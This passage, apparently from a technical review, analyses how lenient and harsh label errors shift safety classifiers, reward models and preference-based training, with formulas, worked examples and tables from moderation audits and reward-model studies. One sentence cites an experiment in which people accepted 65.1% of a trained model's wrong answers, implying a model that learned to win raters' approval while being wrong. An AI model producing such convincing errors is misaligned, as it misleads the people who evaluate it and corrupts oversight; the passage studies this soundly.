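Singh and colleagues' random-sample audit of Bluesky shows a similar pattern in real data, with L at 78%. The sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, so the 95% confidence interval for L runs from about 58% to 91%, but even at the lower end, Bluesky's moderation service missed more than half of unsafe posts. These figures are for the service's own labels, and L could be higher or lower for user reports.

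Meta's count of wrongly removed posts cannot fill this gap, because it covers only harsh errors.

A filter can discard many relevant comments even if a check of a sample finds none. Before labelling the TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to discard about 252,000 comments as unrelated to immigration. They then had GPT-5.2 check 500 of these, and it found none that referred to immigration. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 1,500 of the discarded comments. If all of these were anti-immigrant, they would add more than a quarter to the 5,651 comments that GPT-5.2 flagged with two questions. The check also relied on a language model, which might miss the same coded language as the filter.

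### What if hate speech has no true label?

Calling an error lenient or harsh assumes that the post has a true label. Kern and colleagues write that differences between layouts are noise if a true label exists, but that each layout measures a slightly different concept if the labels from every layout are equally valid. They did not treat an earlier study's labels for the same tweets as the truth, because they saw no reason to trust those labels more than their own.

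Individual annotators do not provide a fixed standard either, because human judgments are rarely consistent over time (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023). The single screen's 51.6% is lower than the other layouts' figures, but without a standard nobody can say whether it is too low.

The direction of error in the experiment on facts and verdicts also depends on which labels are treated as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as correct because they aim to reproduce human judgments about violations. By that standard, the factual labels contain harsh errors. But a platform might want to remove every obscene comment, even those its moderators would forgive. If it treated the factual labels as correct, the direct verdicts would contain lenient errors. The choice of standard depends on what the moderation system is for, so it cannot be made from the labels alone.

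However, the objection does not make every difference between labels a matter of opinion. Annotators in the 2022 experiment called the middle tweets hateful 51% or 33% of the time, depending on which tweets came before. If those tweets are hateful, the rate of wrongly accepting them (L) was 49% in one order and 67% in the other. If they are acceptable, the rate of wrongly calling them hateful (H) was 51% and 33%. Few people would defend a definition of hate speech that depends on the previous tweet, so the order distorted the labels whether or not the tweets are hateful.

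The objection is also much stronger for posts that divide annotators. The expert who rechecked the TikTok comments agreed with the human majority on 96.3% of those that annotators had labelled unanimously, but on only 71.8% of those they had disagreed about. "Lenient" and "harsh" have a fairly stable meaning for the unanimous comments, but a claim about the direction of error in the others also has to specify who decides the correct label and what question they answer.

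## How does one-sided noise shift a model that scores single responses?

A model trained on labels for single responses learns how often annotators flag a given kind of response, which can differ from how often such responses are bad. If the noise rate is constant, a short formula relates the two rates. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, analyzes how such noise affects a classifier.

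### From labels to scores

Take 100 responses that look alike to the model, of which 60 are bad, so that the probability p of such a response being bad is 0.6. Suppose that annotators miss 30% of bad responses and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot responses. They flag 42 of the 60 bad responses and, on average, 0.8 of the 40 acceptable ones, which makes 42.8 flags. The flag probability, q, is therefore 0.428. (In the formulas for merge rules, q stood for something else.) In general,

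q = (1 − L) × p + H × (1 − p) = H + (1 − L − H) × p

Training moves the model's score towards q instead of p. If annotators flag a kind of response with probability q and the model gives it the score s, the average penalty is

−q × log s − (1 − q) × log(1 − s)

The penalty is smallest when s equals q. More labels of the same quality don't help, because they only make the estimate of q more precise. Real scores approximate q, since the result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit the flag rates.

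With L = 0.30 and H = 0.02, the formula becomes

q = 0.02 + 0.68p

Scores then run from 0.02 for a certainly acceptable response to 0.70 for a certainly bad one. The score is too low when p is above about 6% and slightly too high when p is below that.

### How far the cut-off moves

Suppose a filter blocks every response that scores above 0.5. The score passes 0.5 only when p is above (0.5 − 0.02) / 0.68, or about 0.71. A response with p = 0.6 scores 0.428 and gets through, although it is more likely to be bad than acceptable. To block everything with p above 0.5, the developer has to lower the cut-off to

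(1 − L + H) / 2 = 0.36

The table compares this case with two others.

| Labels | Formula | A cut-off of 0.5 on q acts on p as | Cut-off on q that restores 0.5 on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: L = 30%, H = 2% | q = 0.02 + 0.68p | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Symmetric: L = 16%, H = 16% | q = 0.16 + 0.68p | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsh: L = 0%, H = 20% | q = 0.20 + 0.80p | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Symmetric noise of 16% gives the same slope as the lenient case but leaves the 0.5 cut-off unchanged. It shifts other cut-offs because it pushes all scores towards the middle. A cautious filter that blocks anything scoring above 0.2 would in effect block anything with p above 0.06, and a filter set at 0.9 would never block anything.

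The harsh row uses the error rates from the example of 100 chatbot replies in which the developer counted "unsure" as bad. A reply with p = 0.4 now scores 0.52, so the filter blocks it although it is probably acceptable. (The row spreads the errors evenly over all acceptable replies. A real merge rule concentrates them on the doubtful ones.)

Harsh errors can also outnumber lenient ones in the training data of real filters. *Protect* (2025), which describes safety classifiers for companies, reports that a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mainly by clearing items it judged to be wrongly marked "Failed". Some of these changes may themselves be lenient errors, since the teacher could also be wrong.

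### Why the ranking can look healthy

As long as L and H add up to less than 1, q rises whenever p rises, so constant-rate noise never changes which of two responses has the higher flag probability. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that, as a result, a model that has learned q exactly has the same area under the ROC curve (AUC), measured against the true labels, as a model that has learned p.

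This is reassuring for anyone who only needs a ranking, but it also means AUC can't reveal the shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUC more generally for ignoring whether scores match real probabilities. In an extreme case, suppose a developer trains a classifier on labels that miss 78% of unsafe posts, the rate in the Bluesky audit by Singh and colleagues, and that the misses are spread evenly. If the classifier separated safe and unsafe posts perfectly, it would score every unsafe post 0.22 and every safe one 0. Its AUC would be 1, but a filter set at 0.5 would never block a post.

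Noisy test labels do lower the measured AUC. If a is the share of flagged responses that are actually acceptable, and b is the share of unmarked responses that are actually bad,

AUC on noisy labels = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b) / 2

In the example of 1,000 responses, a is 16/156 and b is 60/844. A perfect ranking would get an AUC of 0.91 on the noisy labels, and a ranking with a true AUC of 0.95 would get 0.87. The better ranking still scores higher, so developers can use the noisy labels to choose between models.

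To check this, Menon and colleagues flipped training labels in public datasets and tested the resulting models on clean labels. When they flipped 20% of one class and 40% of the other, AUC fell from 97.5% to 95.1% on spam emails and from 99.1% to 98.8% on handwritten digits. The theory predicts no loss with unlimited data. With limited data, noisy labels carry less information, and the losses were larger for smaller datasets and heavier noise.

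They also found one kind of cut-off that still works with noisy labels. A classifier minimises the average of its two error rates (the complement of balanced accuracy) when its cut-off equals the share of bad items in the data. In the example, 20% of the responses are bad, and the formula turns p = 0.2 into q = 0.156, which is exactly the share of responses that annotators flagged. A developer can therefore find the cut-off without knowing L or H. However, minimising this average suits only products where both error rates matter equally.

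### When annotators trust confident answers

Noise that depends on a response's content can change how the model ranks responses. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowd workers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. If annotators miss 50% of the errors in confident answers and 10% of those in hedged ones, and never flag a correct answer, a model trained on their labels can rank a confident answer above a hedged one that is more likely to be correct.

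| Answer | True probability of being wrong (p) | Share of errors missed (L) | Flag probability (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hedged | 0.40 | 10% | 0.36 |

The hedged answer gets the worse score even though the confident one is more likely to be wrong. A model that reads the text can detect tone and learn separate flag rates for confident and hedged answers. Even a confident answer that is certainly wrong scores only 0.50, about the same as a hedged answer with a 56% chance of being wrong.

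No single cut-off can fix this, because a filter meant to block answers with p above 0.5 would need a cut-off of 0.25 for confident answers and 0.45 for hedged ones. A test set labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because the reversed order would get the higher AUC.

When the error rate is above 50%, wrong labels outnumber right ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that training then follows the erroneous signal for the affected responses. The error rate was this high in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where people accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers. A new reward model trained on those verdicts would learn to give such answers a 65% chance of being correct.

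Not all content-dependent noise disturbs the order. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the order survives under three conditions:

- Error rates depend on the content only through a score that ranks responses in the same order as p.
- Errors are most common for borderline responses and become rarer towards either extreme.
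- The difference L − H never rises as responses become more likely to be bad.

Tone breaks the first condition, because a confident answer and a hedged one can have the same p but different error rates. Merge rules can break the third condition. In the example of 100 replies, counting "unsure" as acceptable makes L 100% for doubtful replies, although annotators make no errors on the clear ones. A model that can recognise the doubtful replies would score them at 0, the same as harmless small talk, even though half of them are bad. If "unsure" counted as unacceptable instead, the model would score them the same as open threats.

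Redwood's injury classifier is indirect evidence that merge errors cluster on doubtful texts. It scored about three quarters of harmless texts below roughly 0.2%. If as few as 1% of harmless texts had been given harsh labels by mistake, and those errors had been spread evenly, a well-fitted classifier would have scored every harmless text at 1% or more. The harsh errors in its training data were therefore either very rare or concentrated on doubtful texts.

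The same problem arises when a dataset contains only known bad items and everything else counts as acceptable by default. H is then zero, and q is (1 − L) × p. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, note that existing methods for learning a ranking from such data assume L is constant. In computer security, however, blocklists mainly contain well-known kinds of attack. A model trained on a blocklist could therefore rank a new kind of attack below a familiar but less suspicious one.

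The 2016 paper shows that noise whose rate varies with the content, but is equal in both directions, leaves decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged as long as the error rate stays below 50% for every response. Such noise can still change the order of the responses. For example, a response with p = 0.9 and a 40% error rate scores 0.58, below a response with p = 0.7 and no errors, though both remain above 0.5. Constant one-sided noise preserves the order but changes the decisions.

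### Which systems depend on the score itself?

A shift in scores can change a safety filter's decisions, because the filter compares each score with a fixed cut-off. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tests such filters and uses two cut-offs for its classifiers. The first maximises the share of harmful examples caught plus the share of harmless examples let through. This is the same as minimising balanced error, so constant-rate noise in the labels should not change the resulting decisions.

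The second cut-off is the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the filter catches all of them. One-sided noise can make this cut-off too high or too low. If annotators recorded a subtle threat as harmless, it is not among the known harmful examples, and the cut-off may be too high to catch it. If they recorded a harmless greeting as harmful, that one error could lower the cut-off enough to block most ordinary conversation.

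Process reward models also depend on absolute scores when developers multiply a solution's step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did. Suppose the step labels have L = 30% and H = 2%. Each step's score here is 1 − q, its estimated chance of being correct.

| Five-step solution | Product with true probabilities | Product with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four certainly correct steps, one certainly wrong step | 0 | 0.98⁴ × 0.30 = 28% |
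| Five steps, each with a 65% chance of being correct | 0.65⁵ = 12% | 0.742⁵ = 22% |

One certain mistake rules a solution out under true probabilities, but under the noisy scores the solution containing the mistake beats one that might be right. The noise has changed the order of the solutions without changing the order of the individual steps. The small harsh-error rate also lowers the score of every sound step to 98%, so a perfect solution with 50 steps would get only 36%, compared with 90% for one with five.

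Automatically generated step labels can be too high or too low. One common method has a language model complete the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the final answer is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong step can earn a high label because the model later corrects itself, while a correct step can earn a low one because later reasoning fails. A stronger model should therefore produce more labels that are too high, and a weaker one more that are too low. The balance between these errors probably also varies with the difficulty of the problem, which would make the noise content-dependent.

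Some training methods skip the reward model and use good and bad labels to adjust the language model directly. The developer then has no cut-off to correct afterwards, and each bad response labelled good trains the model to produce bad responses. Pairwise training uses only the difference between two scores, so part of the shift may cancel.

### What happens in recent experiments?

Two 2026 papers study reward models trained on noisy labels for single responses. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers feedback such as copying or liking an answer. If nobody copies an answer, a simple training method counts it as bad, although the reader may have been satisfied. In the paper's setup, nobody copies a bad answer, so L is zero and H is the share of good answers that nobody copies. H varies with the content, because people often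 copy factual answers into a document but rarely copy casual conversation.

They simulated such feedback by hiding some of the good labels in three public datasets, then tested the reward models against the original labels. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Treating every unmarked answer as bad gave R² values of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55. A method that estimates which unmarked answers are actually good raised them to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. On one dataset, the two approaches differed by about 0.65 when only 10% of good answers were marked, and by about 0.10 when 90% were.

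These figures show that the scores were wrong, but not that the answers were ranked wrongly. Suppose half of all answers are good and users copy a random 10% of the good ones. A model that perfectly separates good answers from bad would learn to score the good ones at 0.1 and the bad ones at 0. Measured against the answers' true quality (1 for good, 0 for bad), its R² would be −0.62, even though its AUC would be 1.

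*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three datasets and gave each response its own simulated error rates. The table shows R² for three ways of training on the noisy labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the labels at face value | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrects for one error rate shared by all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
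| Corrects for separate rates for each response | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The shared rate improved results by between a quarter and just over half as much as separate rates did. This comparison is slightly unfair because the shared rate was also the same in both directions, so it could not correct a one-sided shift. However, GLC, an older method that estimates L and H separately but applies the same two values to every response, did about as well as the shared rate (0.08, 0.42 and 0.70). Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from differences between responses.

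Both teams then used their reward models to train chatbots and measured how safely the chatbots handled harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, Wang and colleagues' correction raised the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.84 with the uncorrected reward to 0.93. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

A constant shift is unlikely to explain these gains. Both teams trained with GRPO, which takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and divides by the group's spread. If the reward is q, this removes a constant-rate shift completely, because q is a linear function of p. The uncorrected reward models probably did worse because their errors varied between responses, or because the noise left them with less to learn from. Both teams simulated the noise, so the results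 do not show how large either effect is with real annotators.

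## Does the shift cancel when responses are compared in pairs?

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which cancel part of the shift. An annotator who is too generous to every response can still say which of two is better, because the error affects both equally. Errors that favour one response over the other remain.

### Why a uniform shift drops out

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses, r_A and r_B. Suppose annotators see each response as better than it is by some amount b. The difference they judge is then

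(r_A + b_A) − (r_B + b_B) = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If b is the same for both responses, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is unaffected. b can vary between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. An annotator who is lenient on medical questions and strict on poems produces the same comparisons as one who is equally strict on both.

The best evidence that this happens with real people comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the left one, the right one, "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters tracked over time, so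 a change in who was voting does not explain the increase.

In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of these votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share stayed about the same (the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points). People judged both answers more harshly without changing which they preferred. The results for 2023 are less consistent, with the stronger model's share falling by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and models.

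The shift also cancels only if people compare the responses directly. If a developer builds pairs from separate ratings, leniency can erase the difference between two responses. On a five-point scale, an annotator who adds two points gives a 5 both to a response that deserves a 3 and to one that deserves a 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected separate ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

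AI judges lose information in the same way. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs to which GPT-5 had given equal scores although one response was better. When asked to compare the two responses directly, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

### Do one-sided errors in the comparisons cancel too?

Preference labels can also have one-sided noise, for example if annotators wrongly pick the left response more often than the right. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that such noise is in one sense equivalent to noise that is equal in both directions.

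Take 1,000 pairs in which the left response is better in 800 and the right one in 200. Annotators make no mistakes on the 800 but get half of the 200 wrong, so all 100 errors favour the left. Now swap the sides of a random half of the pairs, along with their labels. The left response is better in about 500 pairs, the right one in about 500, and each group contains about 50 errors. The noise is now 10% in both directions. In general, if π is the share of pairs in which the left response is better, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates when the left and right are better, the common rate is

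ε = π × ε₁ + (1 − π) × ε₂

Swapping the two responses in a pair changes the sign of both the label and the score difference, so the penalty for that pair stays the same. Training therefore gives the same result in either order.

Equal noise is easier to handle. Let d be the score difference in favour of the better response and ℓ(d) the penalty. Some penalties, called symmetric losses, have the property that ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is always the same number K. With an error rate of ε, the average penalty is

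(1 − ε) × ℓ(d) + ε × ℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(d) + ε × K

As long as ε is below 50%, the reward model with the lowest penalty on clean labels also has the lowest penalty on noisy ones.

Standard Bradley–Terry training uses the logistic loss, which is not symmetric. A model trained with this loss learns the log-odds of the recorded preference rather than the true one, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows for a related method. If people prefer A 80% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped at random, 74% of the recorded labels favor A, and A's learned lead shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

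Nishimori's team tested symmetric losses by flipping labels. In one test, they trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as better, with 30% of the labels flipped. The model trained with the logistic loss ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 82.2% for the model trained with one symmetric loss. They also trained a small chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset flipped, the chatbot beat a reference answer 55.5% of the time using standard DPO and 60.7% using a symmetric version. Without added noise, the rates were 60.3% and 63.3%, so more than half of the symmetric version's advantage was present even without flipped labels.

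These experiments flipped labels at the same rate in both directions, so they show how symmetric losses behave under equal noise. They do not test whether one-sided noise actually becomes equal in both directions, which depends on how the pairs were presented to annotators.

### When undecided annotators keep the left response

In this example, the screen selects the left response unless the annotator changes it. Annotators compare 1,000 pairs of outputs from models A and B. They prefer A in 240 pairs and B in 360, and cannot decide in the other 400, so the left response stays selected in those. The last column gives the score gap that Bradley–Terry training would learn if each model had a single score.

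| Arrangement | Recorded wins for A | Recorded wins for B | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides assigned at random | 440 | 560 | B ahead by 0.24 |
| A always on the left | 640 | 360 | A ahead by 0.58 |
| B always on the left | 240 | 760 | B ahead by 1.15 |

When sides are assigned at random, the default adds 200 wins to each model. B keeps its lead, but the developer needs about two thirds more pairs to establish that lead as firmly as it could from the decided pairs alone. When A is always on the left, A wins even though it is the weaker model. A reward model isn't shown the models' names, but it can learn the same bias from anything that distinguishes A's outputs, such as an opening phrase A often uses.

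The equivalence proof does not rule this out. Swapping the responses within pairs after annotation makes the error rates equal for left and right, but the errors still all favour A. The noise is equal for each pair only if annotators were equally likely to see its responses in either order. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's outputs to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. That error depends on the model rather than the position, so swapping does not remove it.

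Published data do not always show whether the responses were presented in random order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour what they read last. The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits the first explanation, but the same annotators gave those ratings while seeing both responses, so reading order could have affected them too.

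Position may matter little to careful annotators. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the sides reversed, and both people and an AI judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI annotators agreed with people on 63.0% of pairs when the better response came first and on 69.3% when it came second. If the human choices are right, the error rates are 37% and 31%, and random ordering would average them to 34% whichever response is better.

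### Errors that follow the response

Some noise that depends on content does little harm when responses are compared in pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) assume that annotators make more mistakes as two responses get closer in quality, but never do worse than a coin toss. The better response then wins most of the votes on every pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated this kind of noise by flipping the labels of close pairs more often, and its training methods still performed well.

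Errors tied to style do not generally cancel, because b_A and b_B are no longer equal. Suppose annotators unknowingly add one point to the longer response, and the shorter one is really better by half a point. People should choose the longer response 38% of the time, but they choose it 62% of the time. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove the bonus, and collecting more pairs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. The bonus cancels only when both responses are about equally long. Confident wrong answers have the same advantage over hedged ones in pairs as when annotators judge them singly.

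*Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the textbook on human feedback, lists length, formatting, flattery and a strong opening among the features that sway annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn any error that consistently favours such features, though it bases this on theory and earlier work on label noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes using each pair's content to estimate the probability that its label is flipped, since a single rate for all pairs cannot describe errors of this kind.

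### What should happen to a tie?

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", so developers have to decide what to do with undecided annotators.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the "equally good" option so that annotators had to choose one response. Ties then showed up as disagreement between annotators, whose choices averaged out to about zero in 22% of samples. The researchers excluded these samples from training.

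Dropping ties is also common. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons and discarded the rest as ties. In the example above, dropping the 400 undecided pairs leaves B ahead by 0.41. This is a larger gap than picking sides at random gives, because the data no longer show how often the two models were indistinguishable.

A developer can instead record a tie as half a win for each response. The penalty for such a pair is smallest when the two responses have equal scores. In the example this gives 440 wins to 560, the same as a left-hand default with random sides, but without the extra randomness.

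Counting a draw as half a win suits a reward model, which scores individual responses, better than it suits a ranking of whole models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws in a dataset of 106,000 Arena votes were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions, which any model can answer. In a separate test on this and two other Arena datasets, ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by an average of 0.5–3%, depending on the rating system, even though those votes included draws.

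Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry give ties a probability of their own. With d as the score difference r_A − r_B, the Rao–Kupper model (1967) has

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν × e^−d)

and the Davidson model (1970) has

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−d + 2ν × e^(−d/2))

Reversing the sign of d gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges cannot perceive differences below some threshold, and a larger ν means a higher threshold. Davidson's formula keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in Bradley–Terry. With ν at 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, equally good responses tie half the time. If A is ahead by one point, Rao–Kupper predicts 48% wins for A, 11% for B and 42% ties.

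Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both formulas into DPO and tested the new versions on translation and summarisation. They used automatic scores to identify near-equal pairs. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO with the marginally better text as the winner, which amounts to forcing a choice, made the results worse. The same pairs did not worsen results with the new versions, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model.

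Dropping the ties gave equally good translations and summaries, but a model trained only on clear winners learned to give near-equal translations very different scores. The score gaps averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version.

### When both responses are bad

If two excellent answers each deserve a score of +3 and two dangerous ones each deserve −3, the difference within each pair is zero, and the pairs look the same in a file that records only "tie". On Arena, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both kinds of vote as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings, which is reasonable for a ranking. But if the votes had been stored that way, researchers would have seen only that ties had become more common, and could not have discovered that people were growing harsher.

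Forcing evaluators to choose a winner makes it harder to tell from the data when both answers are bad. In *PARIKSHA*, human evaluators still named a winner in 53% of cases where people judged that both answers contained invented facts, and the AI judge did so in 87%. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn Arena comparisons a tie, including those where both answers were poor.

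Choosing the less bad of two answers becomes a lenient error only when someone later reads "chosen" as "acceptable". *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) describes this reading as a common implicit assumption. If Arena had required a winner every time, at least 17% of the winners would have been answers the voter found unacceptable. Likewise, when both answers are good, reading "rejected" as "bad" causes a harsh error.

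HelpSteer2-Preference did let annotators say "Neither response is valid", but the researchers excluded those judgments from training. Rho and Lee use them instead. They treat "reject all" as another option with a fixed score of zero, so that for two responses

P(A chosen) = e^r_A / (1 + e^r_A + e^r_B)

P(both rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^r_A + e^r_B)

A positive score now means that people would rather accept the response than reject everything. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores have no such zero point, because adding 10 to all of them leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

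The zero point also reintroduces the shift. The table shows the same two responses judged by strict annotators and by annotators who add two points to every score.

| Annotators | Scores of A and B | A chosen | B chosen | Both rejected | A's share when one is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| Lenient | 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% |

The preference between A and B is the same in both rows, but A would count as acceptable only under the lenient annotators' scores. Rho and Lee's experiment could not reveal this problem because it replaced the annotators with a sentiment classifier that had a fixed standard. The task was to write positive film reviews, and in that setting the zero point was useful. When a system picked the highest-scoring of 32 texts for each of 1,000 prompts, it wrongly rated 210 of the chosen texts acceptable, compared with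 104 when it wrote only one text per prompt. Raising the acceptance threshold as the number of texts per prompt grew cut the 210 to 63.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking human annotators two questions about every pair: which response is better, and whether each is acceptable. A drifting standard would then affect the answers to the second question but not the first.

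## Are today's reward models lenient or harsh, and are the labels the cause?

Testing whether a reward model is lenient or harsh requires the model's own L and H, the share of bad work it accepts and the share of good work it rejects. A single combined score can be the same for a lenient model and a harsh one. Tests of mathematical reward models usually report the harmonic mean of accuracy on good solutions and accuracy on bad ones, which they call F1. A model that accepts 90% of good solutions and catches 30% of bad ones has an F1 of 45, and so does a model that accepts 30% of good solutions and catches 90% of bad ones.

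Most of the models in the tests below lean lenient. A few lean harsh, and some change direction with the difficulty of the material.

### A reward model trained on human step labels

The closest link between human labels and a reward model's measured leniency or harshness comes from mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 3,400 machine-written solutions to maths problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and models are tested on the same task. Zheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM800K as a process reward model. The table shows this model's results as Bao, Ip and colleagues measured them in *SPRM* (2026), which are within three points of those published in *ProcessBench*.

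| Problems | Correct solutions accepted | Faulty solutions in which the model found the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.7% | 52.8% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 91.2% | 47.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.2% | 33.7% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 87.2% | 27.1% |

The last column somewhat overstates the model's leniency, because a model gets credit only for naming the first wrong step and so also fails if it flags a sound step before it. On OlympiadBench, the model failed on 66.3% of the faulty solutions and raised a false alarm in 14.8% of the correct ones. If false alarms before the error are no more common than false alarms in correct solutions, subtracting the second rate from the first shows that the model passed the first wrong step in at least 51% of the faulty solutions. The same calculation gives at least 42% for GSM8K and 60% for Omni-MATH.

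Judged step by step, this model is clearly lenient, because even these lower figures are far above its rate of harsh errors. Correct OlympiadBench solutions have 8.7 steps on average, so a harsh error in 14.8% of them amounts to roughly 2% per step.

It is also a 2024 model, and this much leniency was avoidable even then. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted OpenAI's o1-mini to look for mistakes, and it found the first error in 75–89% of faulty solutions and accepted 92–98% of correct ones.

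### Did the human labels make it lenient?

Default labels are unlikely to do much harm in PRM800K, because no blank in it counts as "correct". Zheng and colleagues leniently counted neutral steps as positive, but most of those steps seem to be correct. Labellers may still have overlooked mistakes and clicked "positive".

Before any training on PRM800K, the starting model found the first error in only 7–16% of faulty solutions when prompted to look for errors, and it accepted 88–100% of correct ones. The version trained on PRM800K's human labels was much less lenient. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted model had to write a critique while the trained one scores each step, but PRM800K is unlikely to have caused the leniency, since the model was more lenient without it.

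Other prompted models tended to be harsh. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted 1.5% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Neither it nor the lenient model had been trained as a process reward model, so a judge can be very lenient or very harsh without training on step labels.

### Changing only the labels

But labels can change the direction of a model's errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways and trained a reward model on each set of labels.

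For the first set, a language model completed each solution eight times from every step, and a step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. For the second, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and judged its steps. The last row of the table shows how this model performed when Zheng and colleagues tested it directly.

| | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | GSM8K: first errors found | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: first errors found |
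|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels from completions | 91.2% | 62.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Trained on the judge's labels | 99.0% | 44.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| The judge itself | 96.9% | 62.8% | 92.6% | 38.7% |

On OlympiadBench, a model trained on one set of labels rejected 59% of correct solutions, while a model trained on the other rejected 3%. The starting model and the solutions were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference.

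The model that learned from the judge also became lenient, even more so than the judge. On all four groups of problems, it accepted more correct solutions than the judge and found fewer errors. It is about a tenth of the judge's size, which may explain some of the errors it missed.

The harsh result is more surprising because the labeling rule was lenient, counting a step as correct if just one of eight attempts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues argue that such labels teach a model to predict whether a solution will eventually succeed instead of whether the current step is right. On school problems, solutions with sound steps usually succeed. On olympiad problems, a solution often fails after several sound steps, which would explain why the model rejects so many of those steps.

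The researchers also varied how many successful completions a step needed. Stricter rules lowered the F1 score from 40.2 to 29.5, but the researchers published only the combined score for this test, so it is unclear whether the models became harsher.

### Judges of computer-use agents

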